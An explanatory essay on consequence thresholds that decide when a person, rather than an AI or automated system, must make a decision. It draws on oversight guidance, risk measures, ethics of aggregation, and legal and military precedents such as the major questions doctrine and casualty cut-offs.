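# Consequence thresholds for requiring a human decision instead of an AI decision

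## What is a consequence threshold, and why would anyone want one?

A consequence threshold is a level of expected or possible effect above which a person must decide instead of an AI system. Below that level, the AI system may decide alone. It resembles the spending limits in most large organisations, where a team leader can approve a €2,000 order but has to take a €200,000 contract to a director.

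Organisations need a consequence threshold because they now let software make both minor and serious decisions. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares a program that suggests an unsuitable book with one that misdiagnoses a cancer, and concludes that the book program could be supervised less strictly. The cases in between are harder, such as when software cuts a benefit, declines a mortgage or closes an account. Someone has to decide how serious the consequences must be before a person takes over.

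### Automated decisions, and people in and on the loop

An automated decision is a decision about a person or group that software makes with no person weighing the outcome. The software need not involve AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, and its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) includes systems that only follow predefined rules. A formula that stops a payment once declared income passes a limit makes an automated decision just as a neural network would, and losing the payment is as bad for the claimant in either case.

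The distinction between a human decision and an AI decision is less clear when software recommends and a person signs, since a clerk who accepts an output mainly because a computer produced it adds little to the decision. The EDPS does not class every recommendation system as automated decision-making. But where staff rely heavily on the recommendations, it wants the organisation to presume that the decisions are automated and to supervise the system as if it ran alone.

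A human in the loop must approve a decision before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can stop it. The AI Forum's *Define Human Oversight Points*, a guide from New Zealand, and *Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, both draw this distinction. In the military guide, a pilot in the loop uses an AI system to identify a target, then decides to engage and explicitly authorises each stage. A supervisor on the loop monitors the system and can override it, but does not direct each step.

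*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a company whose software scans every applicant's résumé for particular terms and every video interview for signs of personality, then rejects whoever falls short. If no employee reviews the process or the rejections, humans are "off" the loop. A human is "in" the loop if an employee can change or approve an individual rejection.

Writers use these terms differently, which causes confusion. Crootof and colleagues count anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision as "in the loop", which includes some people whom others would place "on the loop", as well as people who have no real chance of doing the job well. They chose a broad definition because lawmakers often put a person into a process without checking that the person can do anything useful there. The European Commission adds a third position, "human in command",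 for whoever can decide whether, when and how to use a system.

A consequence threshold allocates the authority to decide. Like the terms above, it doesn't measure how capable the software is, so an organisation can reserve a decision for a person even where the software would probably get it right. Similarly, Crootof and colleagues point out that a car that can drive itself in all conditions may still have a driver who can take the wheel.

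### Why neither extreme works

An organisation could do without a threshold by having people decide everything, but the volume of decisions often makes this impractical. A caseworker who spends ten minutes on each file gets through about 10,000 in a working year, which can be enough for a small office. A card-payment network cannot have a person review every transaction, however much it spends, because it has to accept or refuse each purchase while the customer waits at the till. The EDPS lists welfare distribution and patient triage among the settings where real-time human oversight of every automated decision is often impractical. The European Commission goes further, saying that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". One argument against it is that someone who approves four hundred trivial items in a morning has less attention left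 for an important one.

The usual compromise is spot checks, in which staff review a sample of the software's decisions for errors and correct the system. The EDPS sees two weaknesses in this. Staff check decisions after they are made, so a harmful decision has often taken effect before anybody finds it. The check also doesn't protect people whose cases fall outside the sample, which is worse if the software performs badly for a particular group and the sample happens to contain few of its members. An agency can use sampling to learn how its software performs overall, but to protect a claimant who is about to lose the rent money, someone has to pick out the case before the decision takes effect.

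The opposite extreme, letting software decide everything, fails because some errors do too much harm. *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a model for allocating humanitarian aid, argues that technology can change the work quickly where a mistake means a wasted trip, but must change it slowly where a mistake deprives someone of aid. It therefore lets the system build a queue for human review but forbids it to reject anyone on its own, partly because a person can answer when someone asks why. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) similarly would confine AI to a supporting role in surgical robots and autonomous weapons and leave the final decision to humans.

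So most proposals fall somewhere in between, and they need a threshold to separate the decisions AI can make from those that require a human. Many organisations have yet to say where their threshold is. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) finds it unclear which consequential decisions frontier AI companies commit to reserving for humans.

A threshold also rests on the assumption that a person will do something worthwhile with the decisions that reach them. Crootof and colleagues warn against taking this for granted. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap" (from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at"), in which policymakers assume that pairing a person with a machine will combine the strengths of both, when it can also bring out the worst of each. They take no collective position on whether software should make weighty or irreversible decisions, partly because they generally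 disagree with one another. But they object that rules placing a person in the loop rarely explain what the person is there to do, which might be to catch errors, give reasons, carry responsibility, or treat the affected individual with some dignity. A threshold meant to catch errors succeeds only if the reviewer is good at catching them, but one meant to make someone accountable to the people affected could be worth having even if it didn't reduce errors.

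### The four choices inside a threshold

A hypothetical national benefits agency uses software to make 1,000,000 decisions a year. The software grants or refuses claims and adjusts payments when a household's circumstances change. Two percent of its decisions are wrong, and the average loss from a wrong decision is €300. The consequences of each decision seem minor. Setting a consequence threshold for this agency requires four choices.

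One is the unit of assessment, the thing whose consequences are measured. It could be one decision, one system, one model, or everything the agency does in a year. The choice of unit can settle the outcome before anyone sets a number. Crootof and colleagues use an elevator to show how whether a human is in the loop depends on how the task is defined. If the task is to move the car up and down on request, no human is in the loop, since elevator operators are gone. If the task includes choosing the floor and deciding when to call the elevator, the passenger makes most of the decisions and the machine carries them out. At the benefits agency, a threshold applied to one decision at a time may never be reached, while a threshold applied to a year's decisions together might cover the whole programme. Whether many small effects should count as one total is itself disputed, and an organisation that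 wants to avoid a threshold can try splitting its activity into smaller units.

A threshold also needs a measure of size. Money is the easiest to count, but the measure could also be how many people an outcome affects, how bad it is for each of them, or whether it can be undone. Some thresholds depend more on the direction of a decision than on its size. Under the aid rule in *AllotNet*, for example, any rejection needs a human decision, however small the parcel. The measure must also specify either expected or possible effect. A decision with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a €50,000 loss has an expected loss of €50 and a possible loss of €50,000, so a €1,000 threshold would require a human decision only if it applied to possible loss.

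The level is the point on the scale at which a human decision becomes required. If it is too low, so many cases go to people that the agency is back to deciding almost everything by hand, and if it is too high, serious errors are left to the software. No formula can set the level, because it depends on how many needless reviews are worth doing to prevent one wrongful refusal, a value judgement that designers tend to put off. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), for example, describes a bank that sets its controls by amount, reversibility and risk, but leaves calibrating them to the bank's appetite for risk for future work.

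The last choice is what happens when a case crosses the threshold. The strongest result is a human decision, in which a caseworker reviews the file and decides. Under prior approval, the software proposes a decision and a person must agree before it takes effect. A right to later review lets the software's decision take effect but allows the affected person to have someone reconsider it, so the claimant has to notice any error. An audit is weaker still for the individual, because it examines the system's past decisions and may never include that person's case. Only a requirement that a human decide fits the strict definition of a consequence threshold, though laws and company policies attach all four results to similar thresholds.

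A designer can also set several levels of human involvement on one scale. The bank in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* lets software act alone on reversible, low-stakes matters. Staff review intermediate cases afterwards, a person must approve anything above a threshold before the software executes it, and some acts are off limits to the software entirely. The EU AI Act also ranks AI systems in risk tiers, with shared legal duties for the systems in each tier, but it bases the tiers on categories of use.

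With all four choices made, the benefits agency's threshold might require a caseworker to make any single decision that would lower a household's monthly payment by more than €200. Claimants would get very different protection if the threshold applied to the combined reductions from a year's decisions, or if the caseworker only audited a sample of the decisions above it.

### Rules and standards

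The €200 line is a bright-line rule, meaning that anyone can check whether a case crosses it without using judgement. The agency could instead have promised a human decision wherever the effect on a household is "significant". That would be a standard, which takes judgement to apply in each case. Road law uses both, with a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour as a rule and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed as a standard.

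The usual starting point for comparing rules and standards is *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow. It distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers supply a rule's content before people act, whereas a court or an official supplies much of a standard's content afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. Rules therefore typically cost more to create, because someone has to study the problem and settle on the number, while standards tend to cost more to use, both for people working out what they may do and for the adjudicator who later judges them.

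Volume therefore matters, because the extra cost of drafting a rule is incurred once, while the extra cost of interpreting a standard recurs with every application. If a rule costs D more to write than a standard and saves s each time someone applies it, the rule becomes cheaper after D/s applications. Suppose, with invented figures, that settling on a defensible number costs €400,000 more than writing "significant" and saves €4 of staff time per case. The rule pays for itself after 100,000 cases, which the benefits agency handles in a little over five weeks. The same drafting effort would be wasted on a kind of decision that comes up twice a year.

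Kaplow adds that when people can easily find out how a rule applies to what they are planning, their conduct is more likely to reflect the rule than a standard whose content is decided later. A programmer at the agency can build a €200 limit into the software in an afternoon, but can't build in a "significant" limit until somebody has interpreted the word.

*Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* describes an advantage of standards when a regulator does not know what compliance costs the organisations it regulates. Under a standard, the regulator can first watch what they do, infer their costs and then set a more appropriate requirement. The drawback is that an organisation that guessed wrong has to adjust. For example, an agency that built its system on the belief that a €150 cut is insignificant must rebuild it if it later learns otherwise. Standards therefore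 look better where such changes are cheap.

Rules work badly for cases near the line. Under the €200 line, a caseworker gets the file of a household that loses €210 a month but has ample savings, while the software decides for a household that loses €190 and then cannot pay the rent. Lawyers call the rule overinclusive in the first case and underinclusive in the second. The agency could reduce such errors by setting different limits by income, household size and savings. It would still have a rule, since Kaplow treats how complex a law is as separate from whether its content is set before or after the act. But each added limit takes more work to write and check, and some household will always fall just on the wrong side of one.

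A standard avoids that unfairness but creates a problem specific to consequence thresholds, which exist to pick out the cases a person must look at. If applying the standard to each case takes human judgement, a person has to look at every case and the threshold saves no labour. If the software applies it, the software decides when it needs supervision. An agency can avoid this problem by applying the standard once to a whole class of decisions, for instance by settling that every termination of a benefit is significant. But that gives its caseworkers a rule again, and they will have to confirm even straightforward terminations, such as those for people who moved abroad and asked for the payments to stop.

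## How can the size of a decision's consequences be measured?

The benefits agency's €200 limit measures consequences only in money. That works for a cut in a monthly payment, but it can't measure the harm when software recommends an eviction or exposes the health records of everyone on file. The best-known measures for these wider harms come from human rights practice, where people were comparing very different kinds of harm before anyone applied the measures to AI.

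### Severity, scope and reversibility

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) set out what companies should do about the harm their business does to people. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously, according to Shift, an organisation that publishes them online. Under the Principles, the severity of a harm depends on its scale, its scope and its "irremediable character". Scale is how grave the harm is. Scope is the number of people it affects, including those affected later, such as residents who fall ill from pollution years after a factory has closed. A harm is irremediable to the extent that nobody can restore the victims to their earlier position or an equivalent one.

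The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adapts these measures to AI in its *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (HUDERIA, 2024). HUDERIA is a non-binding method for assessing what an AI system could do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors consider the scale, scope and reversibility of each possible harm, and add a fourth measure, its probability. In HUDERIA, scope also covers how long the harm lasts and how vulnerable the people affected are.

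Both documents use "severity" to mean scale, scope and reversibility taken together. Here, severity means only how bad an outcome is for each person it affects, which the two documents call "scale". That word is awkward because most people take it to mean size. Even the Council of Europe uses it that way when it asks at what scale a system will affect people and gives local, national and global as examples.

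The severity of a decision's consequences often does not match their scope. To illustrate scope, the Council of Europe lists a chatbot at a charity with 60 employees, a program that filters about 10,000 job applicants a year, a health insurer's system covering 1.2 million people and a digital identity platform for more than 50 million. The chatbot has the smallest reach, but it tells survivors of domestic violence about their rights and available shelters, so one wrong answer could harm a person more than most errors on the identity platform would.

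Reversibility depends partly on who suffers the harm. The Council of Europe notes that the effort people need to recover may vary with their age and position in society, and with the circumstances. Suppose the benefits agency wrongly stops two households' payments for a month and then repays them in full. A household with savings is back where it started, while one that took out a high-interest loan may still be paying it off a year later.

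HUDERIA does not prescribe how to combine the four measures. Assessors may use a formula, a matrix or a set of rules, and the Council of Europe suggests only that the method account for both grave effects on a few people and slight effects on many. An organisation that wants a consequence threshold has to decide exactly how to combine the measures.

### Frequency-number curves

For decades, safety engineers have combined scope and probability in frequency-number curves. On the curve for a chemical plant, for example, the horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives F, the expected number of accidents per year that kill at least N people. The curve covers only deaths, so severity stays fixed. A regulator draws a criterion line on the same chart, and the plant fails if its curve rises above the line at any point.

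The Netherlands formerly used the line F = 0.001/N², where F is the highest allowed frequency per year of accidents that kill N or more people. The limit was 0.001/100, or 1 in 100,000 per year, for accidents that kill 10 or more people, and 0.001/10,000, or 1 in 10 million per year, for those that kill 100 or more. Accidents that kill ten times as many people therefore had to be a hundred times rarer.

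The UK's Health and Safety Executive set its limit at a single point, treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. At 50 deaths, the Dutch line allows 1 in 2.5 million per year, 500 times stricter. The gap is smaller in practice, because British operators below the limit must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and Dutch authorities came to treat their line as a guide that local officials could exceed if they gave reasons.

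The exponent on N reflects how much worse a regulator considers one large accident than several small ones with the same total deaths. With an exponent of 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a tenth as likely. Such a line through the British point is F = 0.01/N, which allows 1 in 1,000 per year for 10 deaths and 1 in 10,000 for 100. For a plant that could have only one kind of accident, either limit allows an average of 0.01 deaths a year.

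The Dutch exponent of 2 gives more weight to deaths in large accidents. It allows the same plant an average of 0.0001 deaths a year if its accident would kill 10 people, but only 0.00001 if it would kill 100, so each death in the larger accident counts ten times as heavily. One argument for this is that a disaster does damage beyond the deaths, since it can overwhelm hospitals or empty a village. The argument against it is that money spent on preventing a rare disaster might save more lives if spent on preventing ordinary accidents.

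A line like this sets a tolerable probability for every size of harm, so a consequence threshold based on it doesn't require a choice between expected and possible effect. But it does require credible estimates of how often each harm will occur. Engineers have long records of how often valves and pipes fail, but nobody has such a record for a model that went into service last month. The unit of assessment matters here too, because risks add up across plants. If 1,000 plants were each exactly on the Dutch line for 10 deaths, the country could expect one such accident every hundred years.

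### Comparing deaths, money and rights

An AI system may cause financial loss, discrimination or a privacy breach without killing anyone, so a scale for AI harms has to cover more than deaths. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a scale with ten areas of harm in a Delphi study. In this kind of survey, experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts considered 24 risks from AI over five years. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

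The middle level, "substantial", covers 1 to 99 casualties or a financial loss of $1 million to $100 million. It also covers major or widespread rights violations affecting thousands of people, and privacy breaches affecting up to 1 million. An expert who thought a risk would most likely lead to any of these harms could put most of the points on this level.

The levels imply a dollar value for each death, and that value changes from one level to the next. The top of "substantial" is 99 deaths or a loss of $100 million, which is about $1 million per death. The top of the next level, "severe", is 1 million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death. "Catastrophic" starts above 1 million deaths or at $100 billion, which raises the figure to $100,000. These values are a by-product of writing each column in round numbers and then lining the columns up.

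Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the entries within a level might not be equivalent. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which the scale places beside more than 1 million deaths, might belong closer to 100 million deaths. After a pilot with six experts, they also raised the lower limit for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. As a result, a $50 billion loss now falls between two levels.

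This makes the study's main result harder to interpret. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies add no new safeguards. But an expert thinking of a $100 billion loss and another thinking of a million deaths would both have put their points on "catastrophic". The paper suggests a separate Delphi study to agree on a severity scale.

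An organisation can set a separate consequence threshold for each kind of harm by deciding how much of that harm is enough to require a human decision. This takes less agreement than putting all harms on one scale, because the organisation doesn't have to decide how many dollars equal a death or how many privacy breaches equal a wrongful arrest. Some frontier AI laws likewise use separate figures for deaths and damage.

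### Why reversibility needs its own test

Reversibility deserves some weight because people can stop and correct a reversible harm once they notice it. Economists have a stronger argument, which is that an irreversible act also prevents the decision-maker from using what they learn later.

If an act is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the option to act differently has a value of its own. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher formalised this value in 1974, in work on whether to develop natural land, and called it quasi-option value. A calculation that compares only acting now with never acting leaves it out. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, applies Arrow and Fisher's idea to decisions by AI systems.

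Suppose a housing association's software flags a tenant for illegally subletting a flat, and such flags are right 80% of the time. If the flag is right, evicting the tenant now is worth €10,000, because a family on the waiting list can move in. If it is wrong, the eviction does €30,000 of irreversible harm. The expected value of evicting now is 0.8 × €10,000 − 0.2 × €30,000 = €2,000. Never evicting is worth €0, so a program comparing these two options would evict.

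The association could also wait a month, which reduces the gain from a correct eviction to €9,000. If nobody learns anything in that month, the expected value of evicting at the end of it is 0.8 × €9,000 − 0.2 × €30,000 = €1,200, so waiting is pointless. But if an investigator visits and finds out for certain who lives there, the association evicts only when the flag is right, and waiting is worth 0.8 × €9,000 = €7,200. The quasi-option value is the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting, €7,200 − €1,200 = €6,000.

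Now suppose that a wrongly evicted tenant could move straight back in, at a total cost of €1,000. Acting at once would then be worth 0.8 × €10,000 − 0.2 × €1,000 = €7,800, which is better than waiting. The software is equally accurate in both versions, so the best decision changes only because its mistakes are easier to reverse.

Li concludes that systems built to maximise expected value will commit too early when their actions are irreversible. That holds for a program that can't choose to wait, but a designer could add that option, and the program could do the arithmetic above as easily as a person. Quasi-option value is a reason to delay, and it supports a human decision only if the person uses the delay to learn something the software couldn't, for example by knocking on the door. It gives less guidance when waiting also does irreversible harm, as it can for a patient who needs treatment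 tonight.

### Can many small losses outweigh one grave loss?

An automated decision that costs one person a €250,000 home causes a smaller total loss than a billing error that costs 200,000 people €50 each, or €10 million in total. If euros and dollars are worth about the same, the first is a "minor" harm and the second a "substantial" one in the financial column used by Saeri and colleagues. Many people would find that ranking perverse, and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether it is.

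In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek imagined a supply of a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. He would have tossed a coin to give all six an equal chance. He argued that five deaths are not a greater loss to anyone than one death, because each person loses only one life and nobody suffers the total. Likewise, nobody in the billing case loses €10 million, and the largest loss to any individual is the home, so the home ranks first. But Taurek's reasoning also gives an agency no reason to treat an error that makes 500 people lose their homes as worse than one that makes five people lose theirs, which would make scope irrelevant.

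T. M. Scanlon avoids that result in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) by holding that people can object to a principle only on their own behalf and can't pool their complaints. In the book's best-known example, a technician is trapped in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuers can free the technician only by interrupting a World Cup match. Scanlon says they should do so however many people are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as the technician's. The lost home therefore ranks above the billing error. But numbers can decide between equally serious complaints, so 500 lost homes outrank five.

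This view has trouble with risk. A system that pays a million people quickly will eventually ruin someone by mistake. The view gives everyone else's faster payment little weight against that person's complaint, so the agency would apparently have to shut the system down. Some defenders compare complaints before anyone is harmed, when each claimant has the same small chance of ruin and the same prospect of faster payment. This permits the system, but it also makes a grave loss acceptable if each person's chance of suffering it is small enough.

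Alex Voorhoeve argues in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) that weaker claims can be added together against a stronger one only if each is strong enough to be relevant beside it. The test is whether someone with the weaker claim could permissibly put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim. Suppose the choice is between saving one person's home and preventing 200,000 other people from losing €50 each. Refusing to give up €50 to save a stranger's home seems indefensible, so the €50 losses don't count against the home, and saving it takes priority. If each of the 200,000 stood to lose €20,000 instead, refusing would be easier to defend, so their claims would be added together and would outweigh the home.

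The relevance view can produce circular rankings. Enough losses of €20,000 outweigh the loss of one home. Enough losses of €2,000 might outweigh those €20,000 losses, and enough losses of €50 might outweigh the €2,000 losses, yet no number of €50 losses outweighs the loss of the home.

Consequentialists judge acts by their total effects on everyone's welfare, so they add up all the losses. For them, the billing error ranks first unless losing a home is more than 200,000 times as bad as losing €50. They can point out that societies already accept such trade-offs. In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Alastair Norcross observes that we allow driving speeds that predictably kill people so that everyone else can arrive a little sooner. The €10 million could also have prevented 2,000 evictions, if clearing €5,000 of rent arrears prevents one.

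In practice, the dispute often depends on an average that hides the worst cases. Losing €50 will make a few of the 200,000 people miss their rent. If one in 50,000 loses their home as a result, four people lose their homes because of the billing error. Scanlon and Voorhoeve would then rank the error first, as the consequentialist already does, and only Taurek would give the larger number no weight. To find these people, the Council of Europe has assessors ask who could suffer the gravest impact from each harm, a question an agency can't answer if it records only the average loss.

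In the philosophers' rescue cases, a rescuer with one dose of a drug has to choose whom to help, but an organisation setting a threshold can send both the eviction and the billing error to a person. It can set one limit for the loss to any individual and another for the total loss. The philosophical disagreement still matters when there are too few reviewers for both, or when someone has to decide how high to set each limit.

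### Scores and gates

Many assessments combine several measures into one score. Canada's assessment for federal government systems, for example, adds up points. In a combined score, low marks can offset high ones. Suppose an organisation marks severity, scope and irreversibility from 0 to 10, and a person decides any case that averages 7 or more. The software would decide the eviction if it got 9 for severity, 1 for scope and 9 for irreversibility, which averages 6.3. It would also decide the billing error if that got 1, 9 and 1, which averages 3.7.

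Gates prevent this by testing each measure separately. The software may decide alone only if the case stays below the limit on every measure. With a limit of 8 on each, the eviction fails on severity and irreversibility, and the billing error fails on scope, so a person decides both. The billing error fails only if the whole billing run is assessed together. If each bill is assessed separately, the error never affects more than one person and passes every gate.

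*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from a research lab at the bank Santander, combines pass-or-fail tests with a score to decide whether to automate a whole role. Automation must first bring a net benefit of at least 15%. Then each of four risks, on a scale from 0 to 1, must stay below 0.70: losing staff know-how, becoming less able to cope when systems fail, exposure to regulation, and losing the trust of customers and staff.

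In one of their examples, a branch adviser whose customers expect to meet a person has a trust risk of about 0.90. If the other three risks were 0.30, the weighted average under their weights would be 0.39, low enough for the bank to automate the job if it used the score alone. The trust gate prevents this, so AI may assist the adviser but a human decides.

A role that passes all the gates still has to keep its weighted average below 0.60. This rule catches roles that come close to several limits without crossing any. A role with 0.65 on all four risks passes every gate but fails on the average, so the protocol requires a person to supervise the AI. The result of this step depends on the weights, which the lab set by internal consensus. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues call the order of importance behind the weights an editorial choice.

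Their gates have a weakness because each of the four risks is a weighted average. The score for exposure to regulation, for example, is based 40% on how consequential the role's decisions are for customers, 40% on how strict the local rules are, and 20% on what it would cost to bring human oversight back. A role that scores the maximum of 1 for consequences, 0.5 for local rules and 0.2 for cost gets 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.64, and passes. A role with the gravest possible consequences for customers can therefore be given to software because the rules are lax and the change costs little to reverse, which a separate gate on consequences would prevent.

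Each extra gate also sends more cases to people. If the benefits agency had three gates and each caught a different 2% of its million yearly decisions, caseworkers would decide 60,000 cases a year. At ten minutes a case, that is full-time work for about six caseworkers.

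## Where does the size of the stakes already settle who decides?

Long before AI, governments used the size of a decision to settle who makes it. Courts in the United States and Germany require legislatures to make some large decisions themselves. The US military has sent airstrikes up the chain of command when planners predicted too many civilian deaths, and US agencies must send their costliest regulations to the White House for review. The courts define their thresholds in words, while the military and the White House have used numbers.

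### The major questions doctrine

Congress often gives US agencies powers in broad language. Under the major questions doctrine, judges don't read that language as granting a power of vast economic and political significance unless Congress clearly authorised it. An agency that loses on this ground can still ask Congress for the power.

A Supreme Court majority opinion first used the name "major questions doctrine" in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could set limits for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction", and had used that authority to push the electricity industry away from coal. The Court ruled 6–3 that those words were not clear enough to authorize so large a change. It considered the history and breadth of the authority the agency claimed, and its economic and political significance. The O'Neill Institute's *Unpacking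 West Virginia v. EPA and its impact on health policy* calls these benchmarks open-ended and finds it still unclear what counts as a major question.

The Supreme Court returned to the major questions doctrine in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency law that lets a president "regulate" imports but doesn't mention tariffs. Six justices ruled that the law gives no power to impose them, but only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the doctrine. Roberts compared the stakes with those in earlier cases. The government had cited projections that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion, and said related trade agreements could be worth $15 trillion. The Court had already required clear authority for cancelling $430 billion of student debt, and for a ban on evictions with nearly $50 billion at stake.

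Roberts did not say at what amount below $50 billion a question stops being major, and size doesn't explain all the Court's results. On the same day in January 2022, the Court blocked a vaccine requirement for 84 million people and allowed another for millions of healthcare workers. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting in the tariff case, called the healthcare requirement "undoubtedly major" too. The Court allowed it largely because the government regularly makes healthcare workers take safety precautions.

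Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, asked whether the tariff power was new, how earlier presidents had read the law, whether tariffs were within a president's usual work, and whether the wording was obscure. He concluded that Congress had clearly authorised the tariffs, and he would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs at all. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson voted against the tariffs but considered the doctrine unnecessary, because an ordinary reading of the law gave the same answer. Gorsuch objected that members of this group had read equally broad language generously when agencies relied on it in earlier cases. Kagan holds that Congress had approved broad powers in those cases. The justices therefore split three ways over the doctrine, for reasons that had little to do with the sums involved.

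The doctrine is hard to evade by splitting a decision into parts. Trump raised the total tariff on most Chinese goods to 145% through a series of orders. But Roberts assessed the whole power Trump claimed, which covered any product from any country at any rate, so smaller orders would not have helped. However, the Supreme Court did not rule until about a year after the first tariffs began. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the tariffs stayed in force until then because the lower courts paused their own decisions against them.

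Gorsuch also gives an example of a change in size becoming a change in kind. The town of Cahaba, Alabama, had the power to license liquor sellers, and it set the licence fee at $1,000. In 1857 a court held that a fee that high amounted to a ban, which the town had no express power to impose.

### Essential matters in Germany

Under its essential-matters doctrine, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court requires legislatures to decide whatever is essential to people's basic rights, rather than leave it to a ministry or the police. In 1978, the court held that only parliament could make the basic choice for or against nuclear power, because the choice had such far-reaching effects on citizens.

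A matter can affect almost everyone without being essential. Parents in Schleswig-Holstein challenged a ministry's decree that schools teach a reformed German spelling, and in 1998 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the reform needed no special statute. The education ministers had argued that, apart from changes to the letter ß, it altered only about 0.5% of the vocabulary. Textbook publishers said they had already spent about DM 100 million on the change, but judges applying this doctrine look at rights rather than money. The court has also held that political controversy does not by itself make a question essential, whereas US judges take political significance into account.

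In *Automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court took a stricter view of police software. Police in the state of Hesse were using a platform from the US company Palantir to search across previously separate databases. They used it in about 14,000 cases a year, 12,000 of them to prevent future offences. The databases included data on witnesses and people who had reported crimes. A state law permitted the searches but hardly limited which data the police could use or how they could analyse it.

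The court made the conditions for a search depend on how deeply the search intrudes on people's rights. If a law barely limits the data and methods police can use, they may search only when there is at least an identifiable danger to something especially important, such as life. A legislature can lower this threshold by restricting the data and methods, but it must put the basic restrictions in the statute. The police may work out the details, provided they document and publish them. The court also struck down a similar provision in Hamburg that the police had never used, because it was judging what the law allowed.

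"Essential" is no easier to measure than "major", and German lawyers have long joked that a matter is essential if the Constitutional Court thinks so. In its 2023 ruling, the court did at least identify which features make a system more intrusive, so legislators can design a law that needs fewer safeguards.

### Casualty cut-off values

The US military used a non-combatant casualty cut-off value for its airstrikes. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes it as the number of civilian casualties an operation could sustain without approval from senior leaders.

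The number of expected civilian deaths at which a strike needed higher approval varied widely. Marc Garlasco, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, said that in the 2003 Iraq war a strike on Saddam Hussein needed approval from the president or the defense secretary once planners expected 30 civilian deaths. Senator John Kerry, in a question quoted in Common Dreams' *How many civilian deaths are acceptable* (2009), put the number at 50. By 2016, according to Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016), commanders could accept up to 10 civilian casualties in some areas, depending on the time, the place and the value of the target, and the riskiest missions went to the White House. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017) put the number for Afghanistan at zero, because civilian deaths there damaged relations with the Afghan government.

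Planners predicted deaths by watching an area and estimating how many people were within the blast radius. They could lower the prediction by changing the strike. DVIDS's official account, *U.S. Military Works to Avoid Civilian Deaths, Collateral Damage*, mentions attacking when a building is likely to be emptiest and dropping leaflets to warn people away. Military Times adds bombs that scatter fewer fragments. If a cut-off encourages planners to make such changes, it saves lives even when no senior official sees the case. But a planner can also get below the cut-off by assuming that fewer people are at home. Even an honest prediction can be wrong, and BuzzFeed News reports a strike at Hatra in Iraq that violated a cut-off of zero.

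Critics say the cut-off came to work as an allowance. The Los Angeles Times article describes it as the number of innocent people each command was authorised to kill. In Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing up to 29 civilians*, Garlasco says that up to 29 deaths in a strike on Saddam Hussein was "not a problem". The same article reports the journalist Andrew Cockburn's finding that officials almost always approved strikes above the cut-off when the target was high-value. The review may still have had some effect, since planners may have dropped or redesigned the worst strikes before asking for approval. But together the two accounts suggest that the cut-off made up to 29 deaths easier to accept and did little to prevent strikes above it.

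The Pentagon removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. In 2026, former personnel told ProPublica that about 90% of the Pentagon's separate programme for reducing civilian harm was gone. They said the team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one before a few posts were refilled. Any new cut-off would need people like these to make or check the predictions.

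### The cost trigger for US regulations

Since 1993, US agencies have had to send "significant" regulations to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that can return a rule for more work. A regulation is significant if it is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year. President Biden raised the figure to $200 million in April 2023. Ballotpedia's *Significant rule* records that President Trump restored the $100 million threshold on his first day back in office in January 2025 and extended the reviews to most independent agencies a month later.

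Inflation had lowered the threshold without anyone deciding to. US consumer prices roughly doubled between 1993 and 2023, so Biden's $200 million was close to the original level in real terms, and Trump's $100 million is less than half of it. A threshold in money needs regular adjustment for inflation, or it will require higher-level review of smaller and smaller decisions.

A rule's savings count toward the threshold as well as its costs. *Economically significant rules*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, counts 243 planned rules at or above $100 million, many of which would remove regulation. It counts 222 in Biden's final year, but the threshold for those was $200 million, so the two totals are weak evidence of which president regulated more.

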